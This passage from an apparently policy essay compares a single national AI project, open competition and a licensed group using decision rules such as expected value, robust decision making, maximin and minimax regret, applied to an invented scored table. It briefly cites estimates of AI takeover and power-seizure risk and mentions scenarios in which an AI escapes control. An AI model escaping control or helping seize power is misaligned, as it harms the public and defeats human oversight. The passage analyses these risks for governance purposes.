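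Policymakers can't settle a dispute over long-term danger by checking who has been right lately. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of the risk to humanity by 2100. Forecasts on ordinary questions can still be reliable. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions in which forecasts generally matched how often things happened, though with systematic bias in some highly consequential areas.

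### What the 23% estimate can tell a government

In Forethought's newsletter in November 2026, nonplus estimated a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. This is one of the few estimates that break the danger down by who would take control. Using gut estimates and a simple model, nonplus gave each route to such a takeover its own probability.

Routes that involve only the head of an AI company add up to about 8%. They are fairly unlikely because the company's own government can see it growing too powerful and has the means to stop it. Routes involving heads of government make up more than half of the total risk. The author thinks the two most likely routes are an autocracy pulling ahead of democratic countries in AI and the elected leader of a democracy joining forces with a top AI company.

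These two routes point to opposite choices. Someone worried about the autocracy might want a national project to stay ahead of it, while someone worried about the partnership would see a national project as a large step toward it. A project might also make a takeover by a company head harder. Halving that 8% would save four percentage points, but the gain would be cancelled if the remaining routes, which make up about 15 points, became 27% more likely. Nobody can measure effects that small, so even an accurate 23% would not settle the choice.

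The 23% estimate also assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and does what its controllers intend. Someone who gave that only a 60% chance would multiply the estimate by 0.6 and get about 14%. That figure couldn't be used directly as the probability of abuse in the worked example, because the scenario there also includes lesser abuses.

Breaking a danger into parts lets a critic change one number and see how the total changes, but it can also multiply the errors. Suppose a takeover needs four steps, and each has a 50% chance if the earlier ones succeed. The chance of all four is about 6%. If the chance of each step could really be anywhere from 40% to 60%, the total could be between 3% and 13%.

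### The case for writing probabilities down

Even numbers this rough are worth writing down. A minister who sets up a national project because "we can't risk a race" has still given the risk of a race a lot of weight relative to the risk of dictatorship, and colleagues can't question that weight unless the minister states it. Written estimates are also easier to correct. Todd could find the mistakes in the early forecasts only because they included numbers and dates.

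A sensible choice isn't always the best one under some set of probabilities, though some people claim it is. Suppose the Licensed group scored four points lower in every scenario of the worked example. It would still do better than Open competition when racing causes accidents and better than the Single project in the other three scenarios, so neither policy would beat it everywhere. Yet no set of probabilities would give it the highest expected score. A cautious person might still choose it to avoid the worst results of both alternatives, and nobody could work out that person's probabilities from the choice.

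The argument supports stating probabilities where people have them, but it doesn't prove that everyone must have them. It is most persuasive against someone who claims to make no assumptions.

### Equal weights

Someone who has no idea which scenario is most likely might give them all the same probability. Philosophers call this the principle of indifference, and it goes back at least to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. In the worked example, each of the four scenarios gets 25%, which gives Open competition an expected score of 55, the Licensed group 45 and the Single project 40.

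Suppose a safety engineer finds "racing causes accidents" too vague and splits it into three scenarios: an AI escapes control, an AI damages a power grid, and a newly released model turns out to have no working safeguards. The scores stay the same in all three. There are now six scenarios, so each gets one-sixth of the weight.

| | Single project | Open competition | Licensed group |
|---|---|---|---|
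| Four scenarios with equal weights | 40 | 55 | 45 |
| The same table with accidents split into three | 50 | 42 | 43 |

The split moved the Single project from last to first by doubling the weight on accidents, from 25% to 50%, although nobody had learned anything about the world. A supporter of Open competition could likewise raise the weight on slow progress by splitting it into five kinds.

Real scenario exercises have the same problem. The UK Government Office for Science started with 32 combinations, cut them to 13 and ended with five. If it had given every scenario equal weight, the probability of any that survived to the end would have risen from 3% to 8% to 20% only because others were cut. Equal weights are useful as a first check on a table, but they aren't a neutral way to express ignorance, because they depend on how the future was divided into scenarios.

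### How likely accidents would have to be

Break-even analysis extends the dividing line from the earlier two-scenario case to the full table, so people only have to judge which side of the line their probabilities fall on.

Let p be the probability that racing causes accidents, and let the other three scenarios share the rest equally. The Single project averages 30 in those three scenarios and Open competition averages 68.3, so their expected scores are

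Single project = 70p + 30(1 − p)

Open competition = 15p + 68.3(1 − p)

and the two are equal when p is 38.3/93.3, or about 41%.

| Probability that racing causes accidents | Single project | Open competition | Licensed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34 | 63 | 46 |
| 30% | 42 | 52 | 45 |
| 41% | 46 | 46 | 44 |
| 50% | 50 | 42 | 43 |
| 70% | 58 | 31 | 42 |

Given these scores, anyone confident that the probability is below 41% should prefer Open competition, and anyone confident that it is above 41% should prefer the Single project. Two people who put it at 5% and 35% disagree a great deal about the probability, but both should choose Open competition.

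The same calculation can be used to identify which probabilities are worth arguing about. Open competition comes first at any chance of abuse of power from 0 to 100%, if the other scenarios share the rest equally. The same is true for a rival's mobilization and for slow progress. If slow progress has no chance, the break-even point for accidents is still 41%. The record of AI forecasts is most informative about slow progress and gives good reason to assign it a lower probability, but in this example doing so wouldn't change the choice.

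Changing a score can matter more. Open competition gets 90 for slow progress, but it might deserve only 40 if criminals could easily misuse open models. With that change, Open competition is best only when the probability of accidents is below 17%. The Licensed group is best from 17% to 36%, and the Single project is best above that. By contrast, if a trustworthy board of experts raised the Single project's score for abuse of power from 10 to 30, the break-even point would fall only from 41% to 37%.

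In the original table, the Licensed group never comes first if the three other scenarios share their probability equally, but it can with an unequal split. If accidents have a probability of 35%, abuse of power 15%, mobilization 50% and slow progress 0%, the Licensed group narrowly wins with an expected score of 41.75, against 41 for the Single project and 40 for Open competition. No set of probabilities could put it more than three points ahead of both rivals. Expected value tends to favor policies that do extremely well in some scenarios, while the Licensed group's main attraction is that it avoids terrible results in all of them.

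Analysts sometimes vary two probabilities at once and map which policy does better under each combination. Mogensen and Thorstad describe how Robalino and Lempert did this in 2000 for climate policy, comparing a carbon tax alone with a tax plus subsidies for energy-saving technology. One probability was that climate change would cause severe damage, and the other was that new technology would get cheaper or better understood as more people adopted it, in ways that classical models leave out. The combined policy did better when both probabilities were moderate or large. Government officials could accept that result without agreeing on either probability, provided their estimates all fell in the same region of the map.

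### When the range crosses the line

Suppose the experts can only put the probability of accidents between 30% and 50%. Open competition is ahead by 10 points at 30%, and the Single project is ahead by 8 at 50%. More discussion might narrow the range to between 35% and 45%, but that would still include the break-even point of 41%.

One response is to insist on a single best guess, such as the midpoint of 40%, which gives Open competition a lead of about one point. Defenders of imprecise probability think a single number is more precise than the evidence supports, so they represent a person's opinion by the whole range. People often seem to think this way, as Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at RAND, argued in 1961. In one of his examples, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, as if red were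 more likely. But they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which makes sense only if black is more likely than red. No single set of probabilities fits both choices, which people apparently make because they prefer bets whose chances they know.

Choosing a policy from a range of probabilities still requires a rule, and the available rules can lead to different choices. The philosopher Isaac Levi would allow only policies that are best under at least one probability in the range. In the worked example, that leaves the Single project and Open competition and rules out the Licensed group. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler studied a more cautious rule, which is to choose the policy whose lowest expected score across the range is highest. Those lowest scores are 42 for the Single project, 41.7 for Open competition and 43.3 for the Licensed group,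 so the cautious rule favors the Licensed group, which Levi's rule excludes. The scores are invented, so the small gaps between them mean little, but the example shows that the two rules can conflict.

The philosopher Adam Elga uses two bets to argue against probability ranges. The first loses $10 if some claim is true and wins $15 if it is false. The second wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Taking both earns $5 for certain. But a person who thinks the claim's probability could be anything from 10% to 80%, and who judges each bet separately by its worst expected result, will turn both down. Defenders of ranges reply that someone who knows both offers are coming can judge them together. Governments often make AI decisions one at a time, in different departments, so the objection still matters somewhat in practice.

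Hilary Greaves, a philosopher at Oxford, raises a more basic problem in *Cluelessness* (2016). Almost everything we do has distant effects that we can't foresee. Helping someone across the road may delay a driver, change whom that driver meets and so change which children are born. Greaves thinks cases like this needn't trouble us much, because we have no more reason to expect good distant effects from helping than from not helping. The unforeseeable effects therefore cancel out when we decide. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness.

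Complex cluelessness arises when there are real reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. One of Greaves's examples is giving to charity. Saving lives in a poor country affects its population, economy and politics for generations, and there are serious arguments both that these effects are good and that they are bad. The choice between one AI project and many looks similar. A national project might lengthen a country's lead and allow more caution, but it might also provoke a rival and leave less room for caution. These reasons don't cancel just because we can't compare them, so giving them equal weight would be a mistake.

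This kind of cluelessness also differs from indifference. If the probability of accidents were known to be 41%, the Single project and Open competition would be almost tied, and making the Single project one point better in every scenario would settle the choice. If the probability could be anywhere from 30% to 50%, the extra point would lower the break-even probability only to 40%, still well inside the range. The Single project would have to be more than ten points better in every scenario to win across the whole range. A small improvement to a favorite policy therefore shouldn't persuade someone who is truly unsure, although a large one could.

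Greaves's argument is easier to apply to the distant future than to the next few years. We can make some judgment about whether weak inspection lets dangerous models through, or whether a monopoly removes outside critics. A government might reasonably act on effects like these while admitting that it cannot predict effects over the next century. But it would then be assuming that near-term effects are a fair guide to the total effect, which is what a clueless person doubts.

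### Tiny chances of enormous losses

Expected value is also hard to use when the stakes are close to infinite. Some people think the future could contain vastly more people than have ever lived, and that losing it would therefore be millions of times worse than any ordinary disaster. The worked example avoids this problem by giving every unrecoverable catastrophe a score of 0, however many future people it would affect.

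Suppose somebody removes that floor. With equal weights, Open competition leads the Single project by 15 points. Adding a one-in-a-million chance that Open competition lets terrorists wipe out humanity, with a score of minus 20 million, lowers its expected score by 20 points and puts the Single project ahead. If someone else then adds a one-in-a-million chance that the Single project leads to a dictatorship lasting for millions of years, with the same score, Open competition leads again. Doubling or halving either chance could change the answer once more, so the result now depends almost entirely on probabilities that nobody can tell apart, and very little on the other scenarios.

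Expected value cannot rank policies when outcomes can be infinitely good or bad. If every policy has some chance of an infinite loss, they all have an expected value of minus infinity, even if one makes the loss a thousand times more likely than another.

Ignoring very small probabilities would avoid this. The eighteenth-century naturalist Georges-Louis Leclerc, Comte de Buffon, suggested treating anything below one in 10,000 as impossible. But like equal weighting, this rule gives different results depending on how dangers are divided. A danger with a one-in-5,000 chance counts, but if someone divides it into ten kinds with a one-in-50,000 chance each, all ten are ignored. Limiting how bad an outcome can be, as the worked example does, is more stable, but beyond some point, saving billions more people hardly counts.

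Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas prove in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has at least one of three unpleasant features. It requires giving up any certain benefit for a tiny chance of something enormous, it permits passing up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk, or it can rank some A above B and B above C but not A above C.

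This matters less than it might seem for the choice between one AI project and many. The probabilities people give for the main disasters are not tiny. One is 23% for a small group gaining control, and Lifland's estimate implies a 28% chance of an AI takeover even under Plan A. Dangers this likely deserve attention whether or not we count future generations. And if a lasting dictatorship and human extinction are about equally bad, we can compare policies without knowing exactly how bad those outcomes are. The better policy is then the one with the lower total chance of either, so the choice depends on whether a national project would reduce the danger from racing by more than it increased the danger from abuse of power.

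## Choosing for robustness across scenarios

When the range of defensible probabilities includes the break-even point, expected value can't settle the choice between the Single project and Open competition. A government can instead look for a robust policy, one that performs acceptably across a wide range of scenarios even if it is best in none of them. Lempert (2025) argues in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* that relying on predictions under deep uncertainty can undermine trust and lead to worse decisions, and recommends looking for robust policies.

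### Testing policies in thousands of futures

The best-known method for finding such policies, Robust Decision Making (RDM), grew out of arguments at RAND about computer models of war. In 1982, while British ships were sailing to the Falkland Islands, skeptics challenged RAND's modelers to predict how the war would go. The modelers refused because they thought their models were useful for insight, not prediction. The skeptics wondered how anyone could get insight from a model whose predictions nobody trusted.

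Steven Bankes, a RAND researcher, later gave an answer. A model that can't predict the future can still show what follows from a set of assumptions, so an analyst can run it thousands of times with different assumptions and learn which ones would make a plan fail. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Bankes set out a full method based on this idea in 2003, and RAND uses it for problems such as water supply, energy and coastal planning. It has five steps:

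1. Build a model that links policies and uncertain conditions to results.
2. Choose some candidate policies and decide what counts as success.
3. Run each policy in thousands of simulated futures, with different values for the uncertain conditions.
4. Find the conditions that the failures have in common.
5. Redesign the policies to cope with those conditions, and run everything again.

Analysts call the fourth step scenario discovery. Suppose a licensing policy fails in 200 of 1,000 simulated futures. An algorithm searches for a few simple conditions that separate the failures from the rest. It might find that the policy fails in 150 of the 180 futures in which the leading developer is less than three months ahead and inspectors miss over a third of large training runs. These two conditions would cover three-quarters of the failures, and the policy would fail 83% of the time when both held.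 The government could then concentrate on these two conditions, and it could address the second by hiring more inspectors.

Robalino and Lempert used all five steps to compare a carbon tax alone with a carbon tax plus technology subsidies. In their model, simulated energy users chose between technologies according to cost, their own experience and what other users told them.

The model had 30 uncertain inputs, too many to try every combination. An algorithm picked 1,611 combinations that were as different as possible but still reproduced the economic history of 1950 to 2000. Their forecasts of emissions in the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten. Robalino and Lempert then concentrated on the five inputs that mattered most and compared the policies by regret, the gap between a policy's result and the best available result in the same future.

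The combination did better than the tax alone in a wider range of conditions. It was only slightly worse in the futures where the tax alone did better, while the tax alone was much worse in the others. Since this comparison covered only a few of the inputs, another algorithm searched the rest for counterexamples. It ran for most of the time the two researchers spent writing their paper and found none.

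All 1,611 futures come from the same equations, so a mistake in those equations could affect all of them. Robalino and Lempert could check their model against 50 years of history, but there is no history of superintelligence to check a model against. Mogensen and Thorstad add that there is little evidence that RDM improves long-term decisions, because the results are still decades away. Existing evaluations mostly cover how people use and perceive the tools.

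Someone could still apply the last two steps to the worked example, although it has four scenarios and no simulation. If a score of 30 or more counts as success, the Single project fails only when abuse of power is the main danger, and Open competition fails only when racing causes accidents. A trustworthy expert board might raise the Single project's failing score from 10 to 30, and compulsory safety tests might raise Open competition's from 15 to 30. The tests would probably also lower Open competition's score of 90 for slow progress, making it more like the Licensed group. People could then argue about which weakness is easier to fix, a question they can investigate more easily than the probability of a dictatorship.

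### The best worst case

Maximin is the simplest rule for choosing a robust policy. For each policy, find the lowest score in any scenario, then choose the policy whose lowest score is highest. If u(a, s) is the score of policy a in scenario s, the rule is

choose the a that maximizes min over s of u(a, s)

The lowest scores are 10 for the Single project, 15 for Open competition and 35 for the Licensed group, so the Licensed group wins. Splitting the accident scenario into three wouldn't affect the result, because repeating a score doesn't change the lowest one. The rule works even if equal gaps in the scores don't mean equal differences in value, since it depends only on which results are worse than others.

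Maximin's weakness is that one very unlikely disaster can decide the choice. Suppose someone adds a fifth scenario, in which foreign spies take over the licensing agency and steal every company's models. The Licensed group scores 5 there and the other two policies score 50. Open competition now wins with a lowest score of 15, whether the chance of such a theft is one in ten or one in ten million. Maximin also ignores every result except the worst, so it would rank a policy that scored 36 in every scenario above one that scored 35 in one scenario and 90 in all the others. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models that combine climate and economics, calls maximin's decisions "often too conservative".

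The philosopher John Rawls, who made the rule famous, thought it suited only unusual situations, in which the person choosing has good reason to distrust probabilities, cares little about gaining more than the guaranteed minimum, and faces alternatives with outcomes that one could hardly accept. The choice between one AI project and many clearly meets the first condition and arguably the third. The second is doubtful, because in the worked example going from 35 to 90 is worth more than going from 10 to 35, and anyone who accepts that scale has to care about gains above the minimum.

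A government could leave out scenarios that are too unlikely to matter, which would exclude the one with the spies. But someone would have to judge how unlikely each scenario is, and maximin was attractive because it didn't require that judgment.

### Setting a standard

Robust satisficing is less extreme. It asks how often each policy reaches a set standard, r:

choose the a that maximizes the number of scenarios s in which u(a, s) ≥ r

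| Standard | Single project | Open competition | Licensed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 40 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| 50 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 50, with accidents counted three times | 4 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

The Licensed group is the only policy that meets a standard of 30 in every scenario. At 40 it ties with Open competition, and at 50 Open competition leads. If the safety engineer from the earlier example splits accidents into three scenarios, the Single project leads at 50.

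Critics of satisficing complain that the standard is arbitrary, and here the standard determines the winner. People who already favor Open competition could insist on 50, supporters of the Licensed group could ask for 30, and both would sound reasonable. One remedy is to agree on the standard before anyone scores the policies, and to tie it to something outside the table. Boston's water planners had their 95% target, but AI has no accepted equivalent. A government could, for example, define 30 as the worst damage from which the country would recover within a generation.

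Another remedy is to show which option wins at every possible standard. With the original four scenarios, the Licensed group leads alone for standards above 15 and up to 35, and ties with Open competition above 35 and up to 40. Open competition leads alone above 40 and up to 65. The Single project sometimes ties but never leads alone. People who disagree about whether the standard should be 20 or 35 therefore don't need to settle the matter, since the Licensed group wins at both, but they should settle a disagreement between 35 and 45.

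### How wrong a best guess could be

Yakov Ben-Haim, an Israeli engineer, developed info-gap decision theory for people who have a best guess but don't know how far off it might be. A policy's robustness is the largest error in that guess that would still leave the policy's result acceptable. If p₀ is the best guess for some quantity p, and R(a, p) is the result of policy a, then

robustness of a = the largest h for which R(a, p) ≥ r at every p within h of p₀

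For each policy, the user assumes a small error, finds the worst result it could cause, and increases the error until that result falls below the standard. The user then chooses the policy that tolerates the largest error.

In the worked example, p can stand for the probability that racing causes accidents. The other three scenarios then split the remaining probability equally, and the result is the policy's expected score. The table below shows how many percentage points the best guess of p could be off before each policy missed the standard.

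| Best guess for p | Standard | Single project | Open competition | Licensed group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 40 | 0 | 28 | Any error |
| 25% | 45 | Already fails | 19 | 0 |
| 60% | 40 | 35 | Already fails | Any error |
| 60% | 45 | 23 | Already fails | Already fails |

The Licensed group meets a standard of 40 however wrong the guess is, because its expected score never drops below 40. If the standard is 45, someone whose best guess is 25% should choose Open competition, and someone whose best guess is 60% should choose the Single project.

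This difference illustrates an objection by Moshe Sniedovich, an operations researcher and longtime critic of info-gap. The method starts from a best guess and works outward, but under severe uncertainty that guess may be so far from the truth that the method never reaches the futures that matter. Sniedovich also argues that info-gap isn't new, because looking for the worst result within a certain distance of the guess is maximin applied to a smaller range of futures.

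Defenders of info-gap reply that maximin requires someone to say how bad things could get, while info-gap users need only say what outcome they require. They also think a best guess is usually worth something. That seems fair for a bridge engineer with load measurements, and perhaps for next year's AI capabilities. It is much less convincing for a rival government's reaction to a national project, where two well-informed people could easily start from best guesses of 25% and 60%.

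### Probabilities through the back door

Mogensen and Thorstad suspect that counting scenarios relies on probabilities, even though it seems to avoid them. Saying that a policy succeeds in most scenarios requires deciding how much weight to give each one, and weighting them equally is very much like calling them equally likely. Rosenhead and two colleagues, who wrote an early paper on robustness in 1972, pointed out this equivalence themselves. Open competition passes three of four scenarios at a standard of 50, which is the same as a 75% chance of passing if all four are equally likely. Splitting the accident scenario could therefore change the winner, because it would give accidents more weight.

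One way around the objection is to count probabilities instead of scenarios. An analyst takes the range of accident probabilities that the evidence allows and measures how much of that range gives each policy an acceptable expected score. But this might bring back the single probability that the method was meant to avoid. If someone thinks the right probability is equally likely to be 30% or 50%, they should use 40%, as the statistician Leonard Savage argued.

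Mogensen and Thorstad offer a possible reply. If the right opinion is the whole range of probabilities, as defenders of imprecise probability think, then measuring how much of that range favors a policy is different from guessing which probability is correct. They aren't sure this will persuade people, partly because RDM researchers often describe probabilities as "unknown", which suggests there is a true number to find. The reply also doesn't help someone who counts scenarios directly, because exactly one scenario will happen.

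The objection doesn't apply when a policy passes in every scenario. At a standard of 30, the Licensed group passes in all four, so the result doesn't depend on how anyone weights or divides them. A government that wants to avoid hidden probabilities therefore has good reason to keep improving a policy until it passes in every scenario, or to admit that it is using weights and defend them.

### Good enough or best

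Robustness doesn't obviously require settling for a policy that is "good enough". In the 1960s Martin Starr proposed choosing the policy that is best under the largest share of possible ways to assign probabilities to the scenarios. This is also robust, but it doesn't require people to agree on what counts as good enough.

Mogensen and Thorstad defend "good enough" by comparing the choice to an election in which each possible probability has a vote. Starr's rule is like an ordinary election, where voters name one favorite, while robust satisficing is like approval voting, where they can vote for every candidate they find acceptable. A well-known fault of ordinary elections is that two similar candidates can split their supporters' votes and let a less popular rival win.

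The worked example can show this if every probability of accidents from 0 to 100% gets an equal vote and the other scenarios again share the remaining probability.

| Share of the range in which the policy | Single project | Open competition | Licensed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the best of the three | 59% | 41% | 0% |
| Has an expected score of at least 40 | 75% | 53% | 100% |
| Has an expected score of at least 45 | 63% | 44% | 25% |

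Under Starr's rule, the Single project wins with 59%. Suppose an official proposes two nearly identical versions of it, one under the Department of Energy and one under the Department of Defense. Each might get about half of the 59%, and Open competition would then win with 41%, which would be a poor reason to give up a national project. Vote-splitting is a serious problem here because any policy can be divided into any number of versions. With approval voting, both versions would keep their full support.

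This defense works only if the standard is fixed. RDM studies often call a policy acceptable if it comes close to the best one available, so adding an option can change which of the old ones pass. Mogensen and Thorstad also think a fixed standard fits catastrophes better. Runaway warming that made the Earth uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it.

They admit that they have shown approval voting to be better than one alternative, not every other voting system. A more practical worry is that if the standard were 30, a policy scoring 31 in every scenario would tie with one scoring 90 in every scenario. They respond by treating the standard as a requirement and choosing among the policies that meet it on other grounds, starting by ruling out any policy that another one beats.

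The voting comparison still depends on weights. At a standard of 45, the Single project has the most votes in the last table, but Open competition meets it in the most scenarios in the original four-scenario table. Spreading votes evenly from 0 to 100% gives accidents an average probability of 50%, while counting the four scenarios equally gives them 25%.

### When every option could end in catastrophe

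A government could rule out strategies that fail a fixed standard before it compares the rest. *The Strategist's Dilemma* (Cibralic, 2026) draws on the philosopher Thomas Nagel's distinction between reasons that apply to everybody, such as the badness of suffering, and reasons that depend on a person's role, such as a president's duty to protect Americans. AI strategy involves both. Cibralic argues that leaders shouldn't simply balance them, because the risk of an irreversible catastrophe should limit which strategies are permissible. In this view, leaders may put their own citizens first only when choosing among the strategies that remain.

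If that is right, the advantage a national project would give one country over another can't justify it unless the project is first safe enough for everyone. In the worked example, if any score below 20 counts as a catastrophe, the Single project and Open competition are impermissible, and only the Licensed group is left.

Real policies are unlikely to divide so neatly, since every arrangement for building AI, including the present one, carries some risk of catastrophe. By Eli Lifland's estimates, a 10% limit on the chance of an AI takeover would rule out all three of Plan A, sabotaging China's program, and racing at nearly full speed, while a 30% limit would permit only Plan A. Even a complete halt might not meet such a limit, because the AI Futures Project thinks it could collapse into another race.

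A government still has to choose a policy when none is permissible. The most natural extension of Cibralic's view is to choose the one with the lowest chance of catastrophe and consider national advantage only if two policies are about equally dangerous. This keeps the order of priorities but replaces a limit with a comparison of probabilities, which people dispute. Someone also has to decide how close two risks must be to count as about equal. If every difference counts, cutting the risk from 28.1% to 28% would justify any sacrifice of freedom or prosperity.

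Another response is to make every option less dangerous. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States concentrate on avoiding disaster whatever course AGI takes, without trying to win the race or slow it down. Its measures, which include making the AI ecosystem more resilient and preparing for rivals' AI-enabled weapons, could help whether there is one project or many. If they raised every score below 30 in the worked example to 30, the Licensed group would still win under maximin, but by only five points, so a wrong choice would do much less harm in the worst case.

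### What researchers have modeled for AI

Nobody appears to have published a full RDM study of whether to have one AI project or many. People have proposed using the method for AI governance since at least 2023. They suggest simulating companies, regulators and the public as separate agents, testing policies in tens of thousands of futures, and letting an algorithm search for better combinations of rules. If every think tank used the same model, they would save work but would all miss the same dangers.

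Interest in simulation has grown since then. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) calls it one of the most underused tools in AI governance. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) outlines a laboratory that would test proposed rules on simulated companies to find those that backfire, for example by driving smaller firms out of the market. RAND's crisis exercises, which total more than 1,400 player hours by Girven's count, are also simulations of a kind, but people play them in real time, so nobody can run them thousands of times with different assumptions.

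*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) uses simulations to compare no governance, moderate governance and heavy governance. On its index of how well people and AI coexist, moderate governance scores 0.991, heavy governance 0.352 and no governance 0.320. This suggests that too much control could be nearly as bad as none, although the model's equations largely determine where "too much" begins. The model also doesn't vary the number of developers, so it doesn't compare centralized with distributed development.

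Work on racing is more directly relevant. In the two-company game of *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), each company chooses at every moment how fast to develop AI, and both risk a disaster once the more capable system exceeds what safety research can handle. In one possible pattern, the leader goes a certain distance past that limit and then waits for safety research or its rival to catch up, while the follower always races. But the companies can also get stuck in a race, even if safety research progresses very fast.

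People seem to behave somewhat like the follower. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and that participants also reacted to what their opponents had just done. Modelers could use such results to set how simulated companies in an RDM model respond to falling behind, although volunteers have far less at stake than real companies do.

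The model closest to what an RDM study would need comes from Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. It covers the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. At any moment,

danger = (danger from the models in use + danger from how fast they are improving) × e^(−S)

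where S is the stock of safety knowledge. A year of safety research at the usual rate adds about 1.03 to S, which cuts the danger to 36% of what it would have been. Going slower gives that knowledge time to build up before the most dangerous models arrive, but it also means living with each model for longer.

A catastrophe at any company ruins all of them, while a company that finishes earlier is more likely to win the market. Each company therefore gets the full benefit of its own speed but bears only part of the danger it adds. When the companies race, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Under a shared research limit chosen to suit them as a group, it lasts 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1%. Gan took the first pair of numbers from a worked example in *AI 2040* and calculated the second.

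In this model, slowing down helps much more than spending more on safety. If every company had to put 25% of its computing power into safety, up from 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 53.6%. The White House Accord of September 2026, in which six companies promised safety controls and audits, doesn't slow the race in the model because it sets no limit on speed. One company slowing down alone helps much less than a common rule would. In the worked example, a license that limited the pace of research might therefore deserve far more than 40 in the accident scenario, while one that only required audits might deserve less than 40.

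In Gan's main cases, having more companies increases the danger, but sharing research can reverse this effect. If every company published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the coordinated pace. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing rivals' abilities usually made a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model could not copy what they learned. Gan's result supports Plan A's rule that companies must publish their research, but real companies would publish late and withhold some findings, and foreign rivals could use whatever they published.

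Gan repeats the main results for periods from 9 to 36 months and varies the other inputs one at a time. An RDM study would vary them together to identify the combinations in which a common rule fails. It would also need to add abuse of power, because the model includes only the companies' own losses. Gan has already found that slowing down does harm if the only danger comes from having AI systems in use and that danger doesn't grow as they become more capable, because a slower pace exposes people to it for longer.

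## Choosing to limit regret

Robalino and Lempert compared climate policies by their regret, and a government can also use regret to make the choice itself. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, sets out the rule, now known as minimax regret: find the largest regret each policy could have in any scenario, then choose the policy for which that number is smallest. If u(a, s) is again the score of policy a in scenario s,

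regret of a in s = (highest score of any policy in s) − u(a, s)

choose the a that minimizes max over s of (regret of a in s)

In the worked example, the best scores in the four scenarios are 70, 65, 50 and 90. A policy's regret in each scenario is the best score minus the policy's own score.

| Policy | Racing causes accidents | Abuse of power | Rival mobilizes | Progress slows | Largest regret |
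|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single project | 0 | 55 | 20 | 40 | 55 |
| Open competition | 55 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 55 |
| Licensed group | 30 | 30 | 5 | 30 | 30 |

The Licensed group limits regret the most. Although it is never the best policy, it is at most 30 points behind the best, while each of the others could be 55 points behind.

### The worst outcome and the worst mistake

The Licensed group also won under maximin, but the two rules can easily give different results. Suppose a foreign AI causes a catastrophe that American policy can hardly affect, and the Single project scores 3, Open competition 2 and the Licensed group 1. The Single project would now win under maximin, because 3 is the highest of three terrible minimums. The Licensed group would still win under minimax regret, because its regret in that scenario is only 2. It also wins under minimax regret when we include the earlier scenario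 in which spies take over the licensing agency, because its regret there is 45, still below 55. Under maximin, that scenario makes Open competition the winner.

Savage's own example is a person who suspects that a ladder is defective. Throwing it away loses 1 whether or not it is sound. Using it loses 10 if it is defective and gains 1 if it is sound. Under maximin, the person throws it away, which may be sensible. But suppose a free inspection misses only 5% of defective ladders and wrongly rejects 10% of sound ones. Someone who follows the inspection can expect to lose 1.45 if the ladder is defective, which is worse than losing 1, so under maximin the person still throws the ladder away even if it passes. Under minimax regret, the person follows the inspection, because the largest expected regret is then 0.45, compared with 2 for throwing the ladder away. Any government that expects to learn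 something from testing AI models has reason to prefer a rule that lets test results change its decision.

*Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) describes a similar case from public policy. A government knows how well off people are now, but all it knows about a proposed change is which of them would prefer it. The change could always turn out worse than the present, so a government using maximin would reject it however many people want it. A government using minimax regret would accept it if the share of people in favor is larger than average welfare today, measured from 0 to 1. If average welfare is 0.4, the change needs more than 40% support.

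The economist Charles Manski has done the most to bring minimax regret into public policy. Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, recommends it to planners who can't credibly assign probabilities, because a policy with a small maximum regret is "uniformly near optimal", meaning it is never far from the best policy, whatever happens. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) describes minimax regret as the most widely used approach in theoretical work on policy choice since a 2004 paper by Manski. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, describes a climate policy study that used minimax regret to weigh the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming. The study treated each credible model as possibly right, whereas modelers usually average their models into a single forecast.

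Manski's doctors can also split their patients between two treatments when they don't know which is better. Minimax regret then tells them to use both:

share given B = largest regret of A / (largest regret of A + largest regret of B)

If the largest regret is 30 for treatment A and 10 for treatment B, three-quarters of the patients get B. A government can't divide a country between national AI policies in this way, but it could toss a coin to choose one, which Savage's version of the rule allows. A fair coin toss between the Single project and Open competition has an expected regret of 27.5 in each of the first two scenarios and less in the other two. The Licensed group's largest regret is 30, so the rule selects it only if the government has to choose a policy without randomizing.

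Few people would accept a coin toss here, since the actual regret could still be 55 after the toss. Savage was uneasy about such advice too. In the early 1950s, someone following the rule would have tossed a coin to choose a side in an even bet that American cars would stop using internal combustion engines by 1970, although almost anyone would have bet against it. The rule can respond to a test, as it does with the ladder, but it gives no weight to a person's judgment that one scenario is more likely than another. For this reason Savage thought nobody could defend it in every case and called it a rule of thumb.

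### A policy that nobody chooses

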